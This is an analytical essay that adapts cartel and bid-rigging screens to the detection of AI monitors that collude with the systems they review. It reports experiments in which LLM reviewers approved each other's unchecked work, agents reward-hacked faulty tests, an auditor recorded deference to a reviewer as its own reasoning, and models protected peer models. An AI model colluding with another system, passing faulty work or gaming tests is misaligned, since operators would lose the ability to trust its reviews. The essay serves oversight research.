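# Detecting covert coordination between AI monitors and the systems they oversee

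## Monitors, monitored systems and what cartel screens could offer

When a company has one AI model check the work of another, the two could covertly coordinate, acting together against the company's wishes and hiding it. They might do this with or without exchanging messages. Detecting such coordination is a statistical problem, and competition authorities have worked for decades on a similar one, which is how to tell from bids and prices that firms that should compete have secretly agreed not to.

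A *monitor* is an AI model that reviews another AI system's work and scores how suspicious it is. The system it reviews is the *monitored system*, which machine-learning papers call the policy. In a typical case, a coding agent writes changes to a company's software and a second model reads each change before it goes live. Companies give this job to a model largely because people cannot keep up. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) observes that groups of AI agents may interact millions of times a day, far more than human overseers can follow.

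However, the reviewer is trained in much the same way as the system it reviews, and its operator has no reliable way to inspect its aims. The operator could instead use an older, weaker model that it has more reason to trust, but that model may not understand the work well enough to see what is wrong with it. An *untrusted monitor* is one that may have aims its operator does not share. It may be honest, but the operator cannot assume so.

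A monitor gives each piece of work a numerical *suspicion score*. Work that scores at or above the *flagging threshold* gets further checks, and work below it passes. A *miss* is a faulty or harmful piece of work that the monitor did not flag. Every monitor has some misses, but a monitor is worrying if it has more than it should, especially if it does so for one system.

### An example deployment

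The arithmetic throughout uses an invented deployment. An operator runs five monitored systems and four monitors, and every monitor reviews some work from every system. This makes 20 *pairs*, each consisting of one monitor and one system it reviews. Monitors score work from 0 to 100, and the flagging threshold is 50.

Misses are hard to count because nobody rechecks work that a monitor has passed. So the operator uses *planted cases*, which are test items that it knows to be faulty and mixes into the work a monitor reviews, under the monitored system's name. Each pair gets 20 planted cases a month. An honest monitor misses 10% of them, or two a month on average. At that rate, there are 40 misses across all 400 planted cases.

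Suppose one monitor misses six of the 20 planted cases that carry a certain system's name. If each case independently has a 10% chance of being missed, an honest pair will miss six or more in about 1.1% of months. Something may be wrong with this pair, but the misses alone don't show what.

### Three causes of excess misses

One possibility is covert coordination, in which the monitor detects the fault, or could easily detect it, but gives a low score because of which system produced the work.

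Another is a shared blind spot. If the monitor and the monitored system learned from similar data, they may lack the same knowledge. The system writes unsafe code because it cannot recognize the code as unsafe, and the monitor passes it for the same reason. Neither is concealing anything, and the monitor would have flagged the fault if it could have recognized it.

The remaining possibility is that the monitor can find the fault but gives lower suspicion scores to work that resembles its own output. A monitor built on the same underlying model as one of the five systems would then score only that system too leniently, which would look much like collusion. Experiments on language models have found both shared errors and self-favouring, so an operator should expect some of each in pairs that are not colluding.

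Faulty work gets through in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Using a monitor from another developer may well fix a blind spot, and hiding the author's style may fix a bias. Neither is a dependable remedy for coordination, because a monitor and system that are coordinating can look for another way to hide it. Idowu and colleagues call distinguishing coordination from mere correlation the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI systems for collusion, and they name common training data and similar architectures as sources of spurious signals.

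### Cartels and rigged bids

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly coordinate when they are supposed to compete, for example by fixing prices or dividing up customers. Joseph Harrington's *Detecting Cartels* (2004) cites a survey in which the median price increase from collusion was around 25%.

Bid-rigging cartels are the most useful kind for thinking about monitors. In a tender, a buyer such as a city government invites offers for a contract and, in the simplest case, gives it to the lowest bidder. The OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025) describe how firms subvert this competition. The conspirators choose a winner, and the others make the contest look real by submitting cover bids, which are too high to win or contain terms the buyer will refuse. Under bid rotation, the firms take turns winning. Some firms may instead stay out of the tender, or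 the group may divide up the territory. A loser often gets its share later, for example through a subcontract from the winner.

Slides from the U.S. Department of Justice show how little bidders need to say to rig bids. One bidder says it could make good money on a job at $850,000 and asks a rival to bid higher. The rival offers to bid $900,000 if it gets the next job. In two sentences, they have arranged a designated winner, a cover bid and the start of a rotation.

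The buyer sees only the two bids, $850,000 and $900,000, not that conversation, and neither bid looks odd. Any evidence of collusion would be in the pattern of bids over many tenders.

### What a screen does

A *screen* is a statistical test that picks out patterns worth investigating but does not by itself prove collusion. In *Roundtable on Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens*, the economist Rosa Abrantes-Metz (2013) describes two strategies for building one.

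The first strategy is to look for improbable events. A casino manager who sees a gambler win at roulette 20 times in a row has no proof of cheating but should still watch the table. The six misses out of 20 above are also improbable, though much less so.

The second strategy is to compare with a control group. In the 1980s, concrete cost 70% more in New York City than in other American cities. Many things cost more in New York, but few by that much, and organised crime was rigging the larger concrete contracts. For a monitor, the natural control group is its own record on the other four systems, or the other three monitors' record on the same system. Abrantes-Metz insists that the benchmark must be free of the suspected cheating. That condition could be hard to meet if all four monitors are copies of one model, since they may all share the same flaws.

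Abrantes-Metz cites LIBOR, the benchmark interest rate that large banks set through their daily quotes, as evidence that screens work on real cartels. Screens raised the possibility of manipulation in 2008, and the official investigations became public only in March 2011. Abrantes-Metz is an advocate of screening, however, and helped to write some of the tests in question. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) is more cautious. It reports some successes, including a Brazilian tool whose findings led to a first investigation in 2018, and it cites a 2016 survey in which 15 of 27 competition authorities said they did some screening. But authorities seldom publish their methods or success rates, for fear of teaching cartels what to avoid, so outsiders cannot tell how often screens succeed. The OECD also says that a screen's output is rarely sufficient proof of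 a breach.

Harrington expresses this limit as a sequence of three steps. *Screening* identifies markets where one may suspect collusion; he calls it a form of triage. *Verification* systematically tries to rule out competition as an explanation by controlling for costs, demand and anything else that could make honest firms behave the same way. *Prosecution* requires evidence that will persuade a court. In a later paper, *Behavioral Screening and the Detection of Cartels* (2006), Harrington stresses that an industry flagged by a screen warrants closer investigation but not yet prosecution.

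The same steps suit an AI deployment. The operator screens all 20 pairs each month, then verifies the few that stand out, for instance by giving the same cases to other monitors or concealing who wrote them. It takes disruptive action, such as withdrawing a monitor from service, only after verification. Because no court is involved, the operator may act on weaker evidence than a prosecutor could. This is useful, but it also makes verification easier to skip.

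### Structural and behavioural screens

Harrington also divides screens by the kind of data they use. A *structural* screen checks for conditions that would make collusion easy, such as few firms, nearly identical products and stable demand. A *behavioural* screen checks firms' past actions for signs that a cartel has already formed.

Structural screens for monitoring are easy to think of. One could flag every pair of monitor and monitored system that comes from the same developer, or every pair that has worked together for a year. Idowu and colleagues argue that collusion is easier among agents that are alike and meet repeatedly, so both are reasonable concerns.

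Harrington is nevertheless pessimistic about structural screens, and his reason also applies to AI monitors. Cartels are so rare that he would guess that even most markets ideal for collusion in every respect don't contain one. Suppose that 0.5% of pairs of monitors and monitored systems collude, and that having a common developer doubles the risk to 1%. Then 99 of every 100 pairs that the operator flags for having a common developer are honest. Harrington mentions an exception, a shrimp cartel that the Dutch authority discovered by structural methods, but adds that he had heard the Dutch economy might be full of cartels. If collusion between monitors and monitored systems turned out to be common, structural screens would be much more useful.

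*Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* (Harrington and Imhof, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of pattern that behavioural screens can look for: collusive markers, which fit collusion better than competition; structural breaks, which are abrupt changes that could come from a cartel's birth or collapse; and anomalies, which competition cannot readily explain. In the example deployment, a pair whose misses jump from two a month to six would show a structural break. An update to the monitor that month could also explain the jump, so an investigator would first want to know whether there had been one.

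### Measuring a screen

Two numbers describe how a screen performs. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest pairs it flags, and its *power* is the share of colluding pairs it flags. Both differ from the monitor's own error rates, because a monitor flags pieces of work rather than pairs.

The simplest behavioural screen flags any pair with too many misses in a month. Its power depends on how often colluders miss planted cases. We assume that a colluding pair misses 30% of them, three times the honest rate. The binomial distribution then gives the following results.

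| Flag a pair with at least | False-alarm rate | Power | Chance of at least one false alarm among 20 honest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 misses | 13.3% | 89% | 94% |
| 5 misses | 4.3% | 76% | 59% |
| 6 misses | 1.1% | 58% | 20% |

A stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but catches fewer colluders. This trade-off is unavoidable with a fixed amount of data, though more planted cases would improve both numbers. The last column shows how often an entirely honest deployment would still produce a suspect. With 20 pairs to test, a false-alarm rate of 4.3% produces one in more than half of all months.

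*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sums up a screen across every possible cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding pair looks worse on the screen than a randomly chosen honest pair, with ties counting as half. A screen that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Counting misses in the example gives about 0.95. (Machine-learning papers use the same measure for monitors, where it is the probability that a harmful piece of work gets a higher suspicion score than a harmless one.)

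An AUROC of 0.95 is very good, but most of the pairs a screen flags can still be innocent. If one pair in 200 colludes, as assumed earlier, only about 8% of the pairs that the five-miss rule flags are colluding, and 21% of those that the six-miss rule flags. Both rules are a large improvement on the structural screen's 1%, as Harrington would predict, but the high share of innocent pairs among those flagged is the best argument for verification as a separate step.

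The table also overstates how well the screen works, since its figures assume that every honest pair has the same 10% miss rate and that each pair's misses are independent of one another. A shared blind spot breaks both assumptions, because a monitor that cannot detect one kind of fault will miss every planted case of that kind.

### From tenders to reviews

Applying a bid-rigging test to AI monitoring requires knowing what corresponds to a bid. The table below lists the equivalent terms and notes where the match is loose.

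| In a tender | In monitoring | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | Reviewed item | A tender attracts several bids; an item may get a single score |
| Bid | Suspicion score | Only the monitor gives a score |
| Bidder's cost | Difficulty of the case | High costs push honest bids up; a well-hidden fault pushes honest scores down |
| Winning | Passing unflagged | A tender usually has one winner; any number of items can pass |
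| Cartel member | Member of a pair | Bidders are equals; a monitor has authority over the system |

The lowest bid wins and a low score passes, so low values are favorable in both settings. The row on cost matters most for the statistics. When the price of asphalt rises, all honest road builders bid more, so their bids move together without any conspiracy. A test for collusion has to remove that common movement first. Difficulty also makes monitors' scores move together, since all of them will give a subtle fault a low score. A screen that ignored difficulty would flag whichever pair happened to get the hard cases.

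The roles in a bidding cartel also have counterparts here. The designated winner corresponds to the faulty work that the monitor and the monitored system collude to get approved. A monitor that gives harmless work high suspicion scores to seem strict is doing something like cover bidding. In the equivalent of bid rotation, several monitors would take turns passing bad work so that none builds up a bad record.

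Testing pairs is reasonable for most of this work. Harrington's *Detecting Cartels* reviews a study of highway maintenance tenders in Minnesota and the Dakotas that tested firms two at a time. Among eleven main firms, it found only two suspicious pairs. Two pairs are few enough to investigate, and a screen only has to narrow the candidates that far.

### A supervisor is not a rival

The last row of the table leaves out a serious difference between bidders and monitors. Bidders are rivals of equal standing who collude by ceasing to compete. A monitor oversees a system it never competed with and reports on it to someone else. A colluding monitor is more like a corrupt insider at the buyer's office who helps a cartel run smoothly. The OECD's guidelines mention such insiders only briefly.

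Economics has a better model for this case. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the working-paper version of a 1986 article, studies an organisation with three levels: a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In his simplest example, the agent is a worker who makes pieces, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the pieces arrive. The supervisor inspects a sample, counts the faulty pieces and reports the number, but can understate it.

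Suppose first that no money or favours can pass secretly between the supervisor and the worker. The principal can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the report is bad. The principal is then as well informed as if it had done the inspection itself.

If the worker and supervisor can make secret transfers, both are better off when the supervisor under-reports faults and they split the gain. The worker loses money when the supervisor reports faults, so the worker is willing to pay for a clean report. In this example, the supervisor's report becomes worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire a supervisor.

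Tirole cautions that this last result is extreme. It depends on the principal seeing nothing else connected with quality. If the principal does see something else, it can tie the supervisor's reward to that. Planted cases give an operator this kind of information, because it knows the right answer for those 20 items a month and can judge the monitor against it.

Planted cases expose a monitor that is lenient toward everything under a certain system's name, but they can miss one that waits for a mark that only the real system would leave in its work. Such a monitor can score every planted case honestly and still pass what its partner sends.

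The supervisor can also help the worker by not looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to cover this. In the standard kind of collusion, the supervisor inspects and then misreports what it found. In the other kind, the worker pays in advance and the supervisor stops monitoring. An AI monitor could likewise read a file, find the fault and still give the file a score of 12, or it could skim the file and truthfully report that it noticed no fault. The scores might be identical, so telling the two apart would require a record of what the monitor examined.

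Tirole also argues that long relationships make secret bargains easier to enforce, and he thinks this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and rotate civil servants between posts. The lesson applies well to AI monitors, because operators can move them among systems far more easily than a ministry can move its staff.

### No prices and no profits

Cartel theory explains collusion in terms of profit. In Harrington's account, a cartel holds together when each firm expects to lose more from the later collapse of high prices than it would gain by cheating today. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, define a firm as competing if its price maximises its current profit, given what the other firms do. One can then test for collusion by checking whether a firm gave up current profit.

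No such test exists for a monitor. It has no earnings records for an operator to check, and its goals may not resemble profit. Tirole's secret transfers may also be absent. If a monitor and a monitored system happen to have the same goal, letting faulty work pass serves the monitor's goal without any transfer between them. There may then be no bargain for a reward scheme to break up.

An operator testing a monitor has a compensating advantage over a competition authority, because it knows that every planted case is faulty. The authority rarely knows a firm's costs, so it must estimate what an honest bid would have been. The operator can therefore use accuracy instead of profit as the benchmark. An honest monitor scores the work as accurately as it can, whoever wrote it. The operator must still estimate how accurate the monitor can be, and blind spots complicate that estimate.

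Chassang and Ortner describe a gap between how law and theory define collusion. American courts in recent decades have looked for evidence that firms communicated, while game theorists look only at conduct. The game theorists' approach seems better for AI oversight, because an operator whose monitor reliably approves one system's faulty work has a problem whether or not the monitor and the system ever exchanged a message.

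### What others have proposed for AI

Idowu and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to apply anti-collusion tools to AI, though they study groups of AI agents in general. They sort the tools used against human collusion into five families and look for an AI counterpart to each.

For AI agents, sanctions become penalties in the reward, the loss of tools or memory, or exclusion from the system. The paper cites a simulation in which pricing algorithms learned to collude and a penalty on above-average prices drove the collusion toward zero. Leniency, the practice of sparing the first cartel member to confess, becomes immunity for the first agent that reports a scheme. The proposals for monitoring and auditing are the most relevant here. The paper recommends logging messages, actions and memory from the start, running statistical screens on the logs, and auditing at random as well as on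 suspicion, so that agents cannot predict when they will be audited. An audit might replay an episode with communication disturbed to see whether the agents still coordinate. For market design, the paper suggests hiding agents' identities from one another and mixing models from different developers. For governance, it recommends keeping the team that tunes the agents away from the detection thresholds and rotating the overseers.

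Most of this assumes that the overseer can be trusted. The paper describes overseer agents as having no stake in the task they watch, but an operator cannot assume this of an untrusted monitor. Idowu and colleagues note that an AI overseer might be corrupted by the agents it oversees, and that preventing this requires governance of the governance layer. But they give the problem only a few lines and do not discuss its statistical side.

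They are more helpful on a problem that human cartels do not pose. A firm keeps its identity for years, whereas a developer can copy, modify or restart a model at almost no cost. The paper treats this mainly as a way to escape punishment, but it is just as bad for screens, which need a long record of the same pair. If the operator in the example replaces its monitors every month, it has 20 planted cases to judge each pair by, and the table above shows that 20 cases can settle very little.

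*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* is a conceptual paper that reports no experiments and leaves the testing of these mechanisms to future work. It offers an argument, but no data, on whether a cartel screen would succeed on real monitoring logs. It also warns that nobody may yet know what honest, uncoordinated behaviour looks like in a new use of AI, a difficulty that applies to every behavioural screen.

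## How AI reviewers come to approve each other's unchecked work

Recognising collusion from behaviour requires knowing how honest reviewers behave. Several experiments from 2026 provide this baseline. The researchers gave AI agents a rule that new agents mostly follow, to see when agents begin to break it and what makes them stop.

### A rule that only permits rejection

The central experiment comes from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). Two agents, Alice and Bob, work side by side for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent gets its own task, such as deciding whether a short program matches its specification. They then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept under the rules only if it has received the other's complete raw log, which records every tool call the other made. But each agent can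 send only five messages of 200 characters, and a log is typically between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long. The log never fits, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject.

The pair earns 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth about the other agent's work, whether or not the log arrived. Most of the work is correct, so accepting usually earns the points. After each episode, each agent learns whether its verdict was right and writes a private note about what happened. It remembers all of this in later episodes.

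In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) count an episode as collusive if both agents accept, and a run as collusive if it contains at least one such episode. By this measure, 93.6% of runs across ten models were collusive, but the share of collusive episodes varied widely between models. On ten task sequences that they rescored, Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14% of episodes and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85%. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks of the ten models, colluded in 82%.

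Shi and colleagues distinguish two routes into collusion. In an explicit agreement, one agent proposes in the chat that both accept, and the other agrees. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) quotes a Gemini agent that said full logs would not fit and suggested accepting whenever the conclusions seemed reasonable. In private relaxation, an agent decides on its own that a summary is good enough and starts to accept. Once its partner has reached the same conclusion, the two approve each other's work without having made a deal.

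Private relaxation was the more common route to collusion in Cahyono's own runs of the game. Only 9 of the 45 colluding pairs began with an explicit agreement, and none of the 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs did. Searching the messages for an agreement would therefore have missed the other 36 pairs.

### Why accurate feedback teaches the habit

Luo and colleagues show that the problem arises because the feedback in this game is truthful. If a reviewer has no log and its partner's work is correct with probability *p*, accepting scores 10*p* points on average and rejecting scores 10(1 − *p*), so accepting scores higher whenever *p* is above one half. The model they studied, Qwen3.6-27B, solved about 87% of its tasks, which gave accepting blindly an expected score of 8.7 points and rejecting, as the rule requires, 1.3. An agent that obeys the rule therefore learns after most episodes that its verdict was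 wrong.

In the runs that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. After such a note, an agent that had been rejecting work accepted the next time in 63.8% of cases, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 97.2% and 0%.

One might hope to fix this by penalising reviewers that accept faulty work. Luo and colleagues work out how large the penalty would have to be. Let a correct verdict earn 1 point and a wrong one cost 1 point, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. Without the log, accepting still pays better as long as

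λ < (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.87 the penalty must exceed about 11 points, and at *p* = 0.95 it must exceed 36. More reliable work therefore requires a harsher penalty to keep reviewers from approving it unchecked. But reliability doesn't explain the differences between models. Gemma solved 86% of its tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash 83.5%, so their incentives were similar, yet one colluded six times as often as the other.

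Luo and colleagues' remedy is to train reviewers with rewards that depend on the evidence behind a verdict. A reviewer who doesn't have the log loses a point for accepting the work and nothing for rejecting it, whether or not the work is sound. A reviewer who has the log gains a point for a correct verdict and loses one for a wrong verdict. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode runs and tested it on ten-episode runs with new tasks. The share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, and the share of tasks solved hardly changed. The agents accepted 21 of the 26 faulty pieces of work in these runs before training, and only one after it.

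In a version of the game where the log could be sent, the model accepted 92.3% of the time once the log had arrived, about as often as before, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. However, 33.0% of its verdicts in that version accepted work without a verified complete log, down from 47.5%. Many of these verdicts followed a log that was nearly complete or in a slightly different format. The method also needs a rule that a program can check, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether training on one such rule carries over to another.

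### What ends the habit and what does not

Cahyono asked what keeps collusion going after it has formed. The study used the same game, but with only code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages instead of five. Both agents in a pair were the same model, either GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Once both agents had accepted in two episodes, Cahyono saved the pair's whole history, collecting 15 histories for each model, or 45 in all.

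Many continuations then started from each saved history, and each continuation changed one thing. This design compares every pair of agents with itself, so differences in how pairs came to collude cannot explain the results. The study consists of 1,325 runs. The table shows the share of post-change episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change after collusion formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
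|---|---|---|---|
| None; reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops silently | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops; new partner for one agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops; loss of past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops; loss of private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
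| Reward stops; loss of reasons for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops; loss of all memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never had a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the habit, but collusion continued without it. DeepSeek and Gemini colluded at almost the same rate even when each episode began with a notice that rewards had ended. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell to 56%, but it fell in only 8 of the 15 histories, which could be chance.

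Penalizing each acceptance without the log did little by itself to reduce collusion. Adding a message that identified the violation reduced GPT-6-Luna's collusion in all 15 histories, but the other two models still colluded in more than 80% of episodes.

The zeros for replacing a partner are misleading because they measure how often both agents accepted, and the newcomer never did. The agent that stayed kept accepting unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agents about the replacement made no difference.

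If the reward continued, collusion often came back. Cahyono counted it as re-formed once both agents had accepted in two more episodes. Within five episodes, this happened in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. With DeepSeek pairs, collusion formed in every run either way. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was built on a different model.

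Wiping all memory stopped the collusion in every model, but partial wipes were unreliable. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost its past messages, while DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part it lost. Private notes seem to matter more for starting collusion than for sustaining it, since deleting them had little effect on any model. In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last five episodes gradually stopped accepting unchecked work as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

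The cleanest fix was to repair the channel. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit, then made Bob's work faulty. Agents that had previously colluded accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. They could still recognise bad work and almost always rejected it once they could see it.

These figures may overstate how persistent collusion is. Cahyono used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might also stop more easily. Persistence also depends on the task. In five GPT-6-Luna histories with database searches instead of code, the notice that rewards had ended cut collusion to 1 episode in 25.

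### Private talk and actual advantage

Collusion is easy to count in this game because the rule is clear. It is harder to measure when agents share only a common goal, such as dividing up software tasks efficiently. For that case, *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) defines *coalition advantage* as the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside. An agent's regret is the reward it missed by not choosing its best option, given what everyone else chose. If two colluders each missed 1 point and four other agents each missed 4, the coalition advantage is 3.

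In one experiment, the researchers instructed some agents to favour each other and gave them a private channel. An auditor built on the same model as the agents read the channel and used the public message board to report any coalition planning. Over 40 pairs of runs, the audit cut coalition advantage from 3.799 to 0.417. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.7 to 6.1, so the audit very probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

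The auditor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, even a harmless one. Honest colleagues make such agreements all the time, so the audit's false-alarm rate, which Nakamura and colleagues do not give, could well be high.

Another result suggests caution in treating messages as evidence of collusion. The researchers gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and repeated this with 19 models. A language model rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and its scores rose by 0.51 on average. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain. Agents can therefore talk suspiciously without acting on it, and Cahyono's pairs mostly colluded with no suspicious talk.

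For monitors, the closest equivalent to coalition advantage is how much less accurate a monitor is on one system's work than on other systems' work. Coalition advantage does not apply directly because it requires a known coalition and a reward for each agent.

### Cheating that spreads past an honest reviewer

Bad conduct can also spread among monitored systems while the reviewer does its job. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

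Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The result depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer that decided what to accept approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, although nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. The reviewer's record of catching cheats would show that the systems had no arrangement with it, though an operator who found the same kind of fault in one system after another might suspect one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also found that cheating spread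 between coding agents through code, shared memory and written plans, and that code review reduced the number of cheats that got through.

Vaid's agents were workers, but monitors that can read each other's past verdicts might become lenient in the same way. They would then be useless as a control group for a suspect monitor. Vaid's results suggest that keeping memories separate would help. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank, with rates of 39% and 32%.

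### From mutual review to a one-way monitor

Alice and Bob review each other, whereas a monitored system has no say over its monitor. But an agent's habit of accepting work without the log does not depend much on its partner doing the same. Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with one they had trained to insist on the log. The untrained agent still accepted without the log 69.0% of the time, though its partner almost never did, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent. The habit seems to come from feedback on the reviewer's own verdicts, which a monitor can also receive.

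If an operator tells its monitor after every flag whether the work was faulty, and nearly all work is sound, most flags on doubtful items will turn out to be wrong. A monitor that remembers this feedback has a reason to flag less. A monitor that keeps no memory between reviews could not learn to flag less from the feedback during use, but it might if the operator trained it on the same feedback.

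There are two larger differences. First, a monitor can usually read the work it scores. Alice and Bob could not, and Cahyono's agents became strict as soon as they could read it. Second, the agents did not hide what they were doing. In an exploratory test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked colluding agents whether the complete log had arrived. Their partner would lose 10 points if they said no. They told the truth all 60 times, although they had accepted the work in 50 of the 60 verdicts. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked them to accept it anyway, they accepted the wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

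This is collusion in the sense that both sides break a rule together and gain from it, but they don't conceal it, so it isn't covert. The agents waived a rule they could not satisfy because they benefited from waiving it. Nothing suggests that they shared a hidden aim, such as getting harmful code into a product. Nakamura and colleagues gave some of their agents a hidden aim, but there is some evidence that such aims can also arise without instruction. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models acted to protect another model without being asked.

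*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) comes closer to one-way oversight. It used language models as auditors judging a client's figures. When the client offered an inducement, the auditor reported it and did not shift its judgment toward the client's interest. But an auditor could defer to a human reviewer's unsupported opinion. Agents that changed their figure in this way mostly did not cite the reviewer and recorded the new figure as the result of their own reasoning. A log of stated reasons would then not show where the judgment came from, even though nobody had set out to deceive.

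### What a log would show

The most useful finding for an operator is that collusion starts at an identifiable point. In Luo and colleagues' ten runs with the untrained model, each pair first colluded between the second and sixth episodes, most often in the fourth, and all ten colluded in every episode from the eighth onward. This distinguishes collusion from a blind spot, because a monitor that cannot recognise a kind of fault will miss it from the start.

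When a monitor starts approving work without checking it, the change shows up in the order of its misses as well as in their number. Suppose a pair in the example deployment misses five of its 20 planted cases in a month. If the misses fall at random, all five will land among the last ten cases only about 1.6% of the time. An operator that keeps only monthly totals loses this evidence. The operator should choose the dividing date before looking at the record, for instance the day the monitor began to receive feedback, because almost any record will seem to have a turning point if one searches for it.

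Honest reviewers can also become more lenient over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. They also left fewer comments, which suggests they read less carefully, though the code may also have improved. This change was gradual compared with that in Luo and colleagues' agents, which went from never colluding to always colluding within a few episodes. A sudden change is therefore more suspicious than a gradual one, unless an update to either model explains it.

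*Persistence after the incentive ends* is a second trace. If a monitor became lenient while it was getting feedback, the operator can stop the feedback and see whether it becomes strict again. Cahyono's results suggest that it often won't. Persistent leniency alone is weak evidence, because a blind spot persists too. But a monitor that was strict at first, became lenient under feedback and stayed lenient afterwards has learned to be lenient, because a blind spot would not produce that sequence.

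The third trace is a *change when a partner is replaced*, and the change depends on which partner it is. If the operator replaces the monitor, Cahyono's results with newcomers suggest that misses should fall at once and may gradually return if the feedback continues. If the operator replaces the monitored system, the old monitor will probably stay lenient, though perhaps less so. GPT-6-Luna agents accepted 88% of the time with their old partner and 73% with a new one; for Gemini the figures were 100% and 56%.

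Any test that looks for a monitor favouring one particular system may fail to detect a learned habit of leniency. A monitor with such a habit may be nearly as lenient toward the other four systems, in which case its misses on the suspect system would look normal by comparison. The operator also needs to compare the monitor with other monitors and with its own earlier record.

Monitors' written reasons may provide some further evidence. In Luo and colleagues' runs, more than half of the model's verdicts appealed to earlier episodes before training, and only 2% did afterward. A monitor deserves a closer look if it justifies a low score by how past reviews turned out and doesn't mention the file's contents.

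All of these traces come from agents that learned to be lenient while working. A monitor and a system that shared an aim from the start might show no shift toward leniency, and would not need a reward for it. To find them, an operator would have to look for anomalies in the scores themselves.

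## Screens for too little variation

The simplest anomaly of this kind is a set of numbers that should vary but hardly does. In the 1950s, seven firms each bid exactly $198,438.24 to supply conductor cable to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power producer owned by the US government. *Screens for Conspiracies and Their Multiple Applications* (Abrantes-Metz and Bajari, 2012) points out that seven independent bids would almost never match to eight digits. Few cartels are so careless. The U.S. Department of Justice set up a unit in the 1970s to investigate identical bids, and it found no conspiracies in six years. Later screens look for bids or prices that differ, but by less than they would under competition.

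### Why collusion compresses prices

A competing firm changes its price when its costs change. A cartel is slower to do so because, as Abrantes-Metz (2010) explains in *Screening Devices for Detecting Collusion*, its members have to meet, agree on each change, and get one another to reveal their costs. Keeping one price is often easier. A cartel may also pass on only part of a cost increase so that customers don't become suspicious. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari compare a cartel to a filter that weakens cost shocks before they reach the price.

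In a tender, cover bids also keep prices close together, because each needs to be only a little higher than the winner's. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) describes how road builders in the Swiss region of See-Gaster did this. The firms exchanged their intended bids at a meeting, and the designated winner sometimes had to bid the average of them. Any firm below the winner's price then raised its bid, generally to at least 2–3% above that price.

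### The frozen-perch cartel

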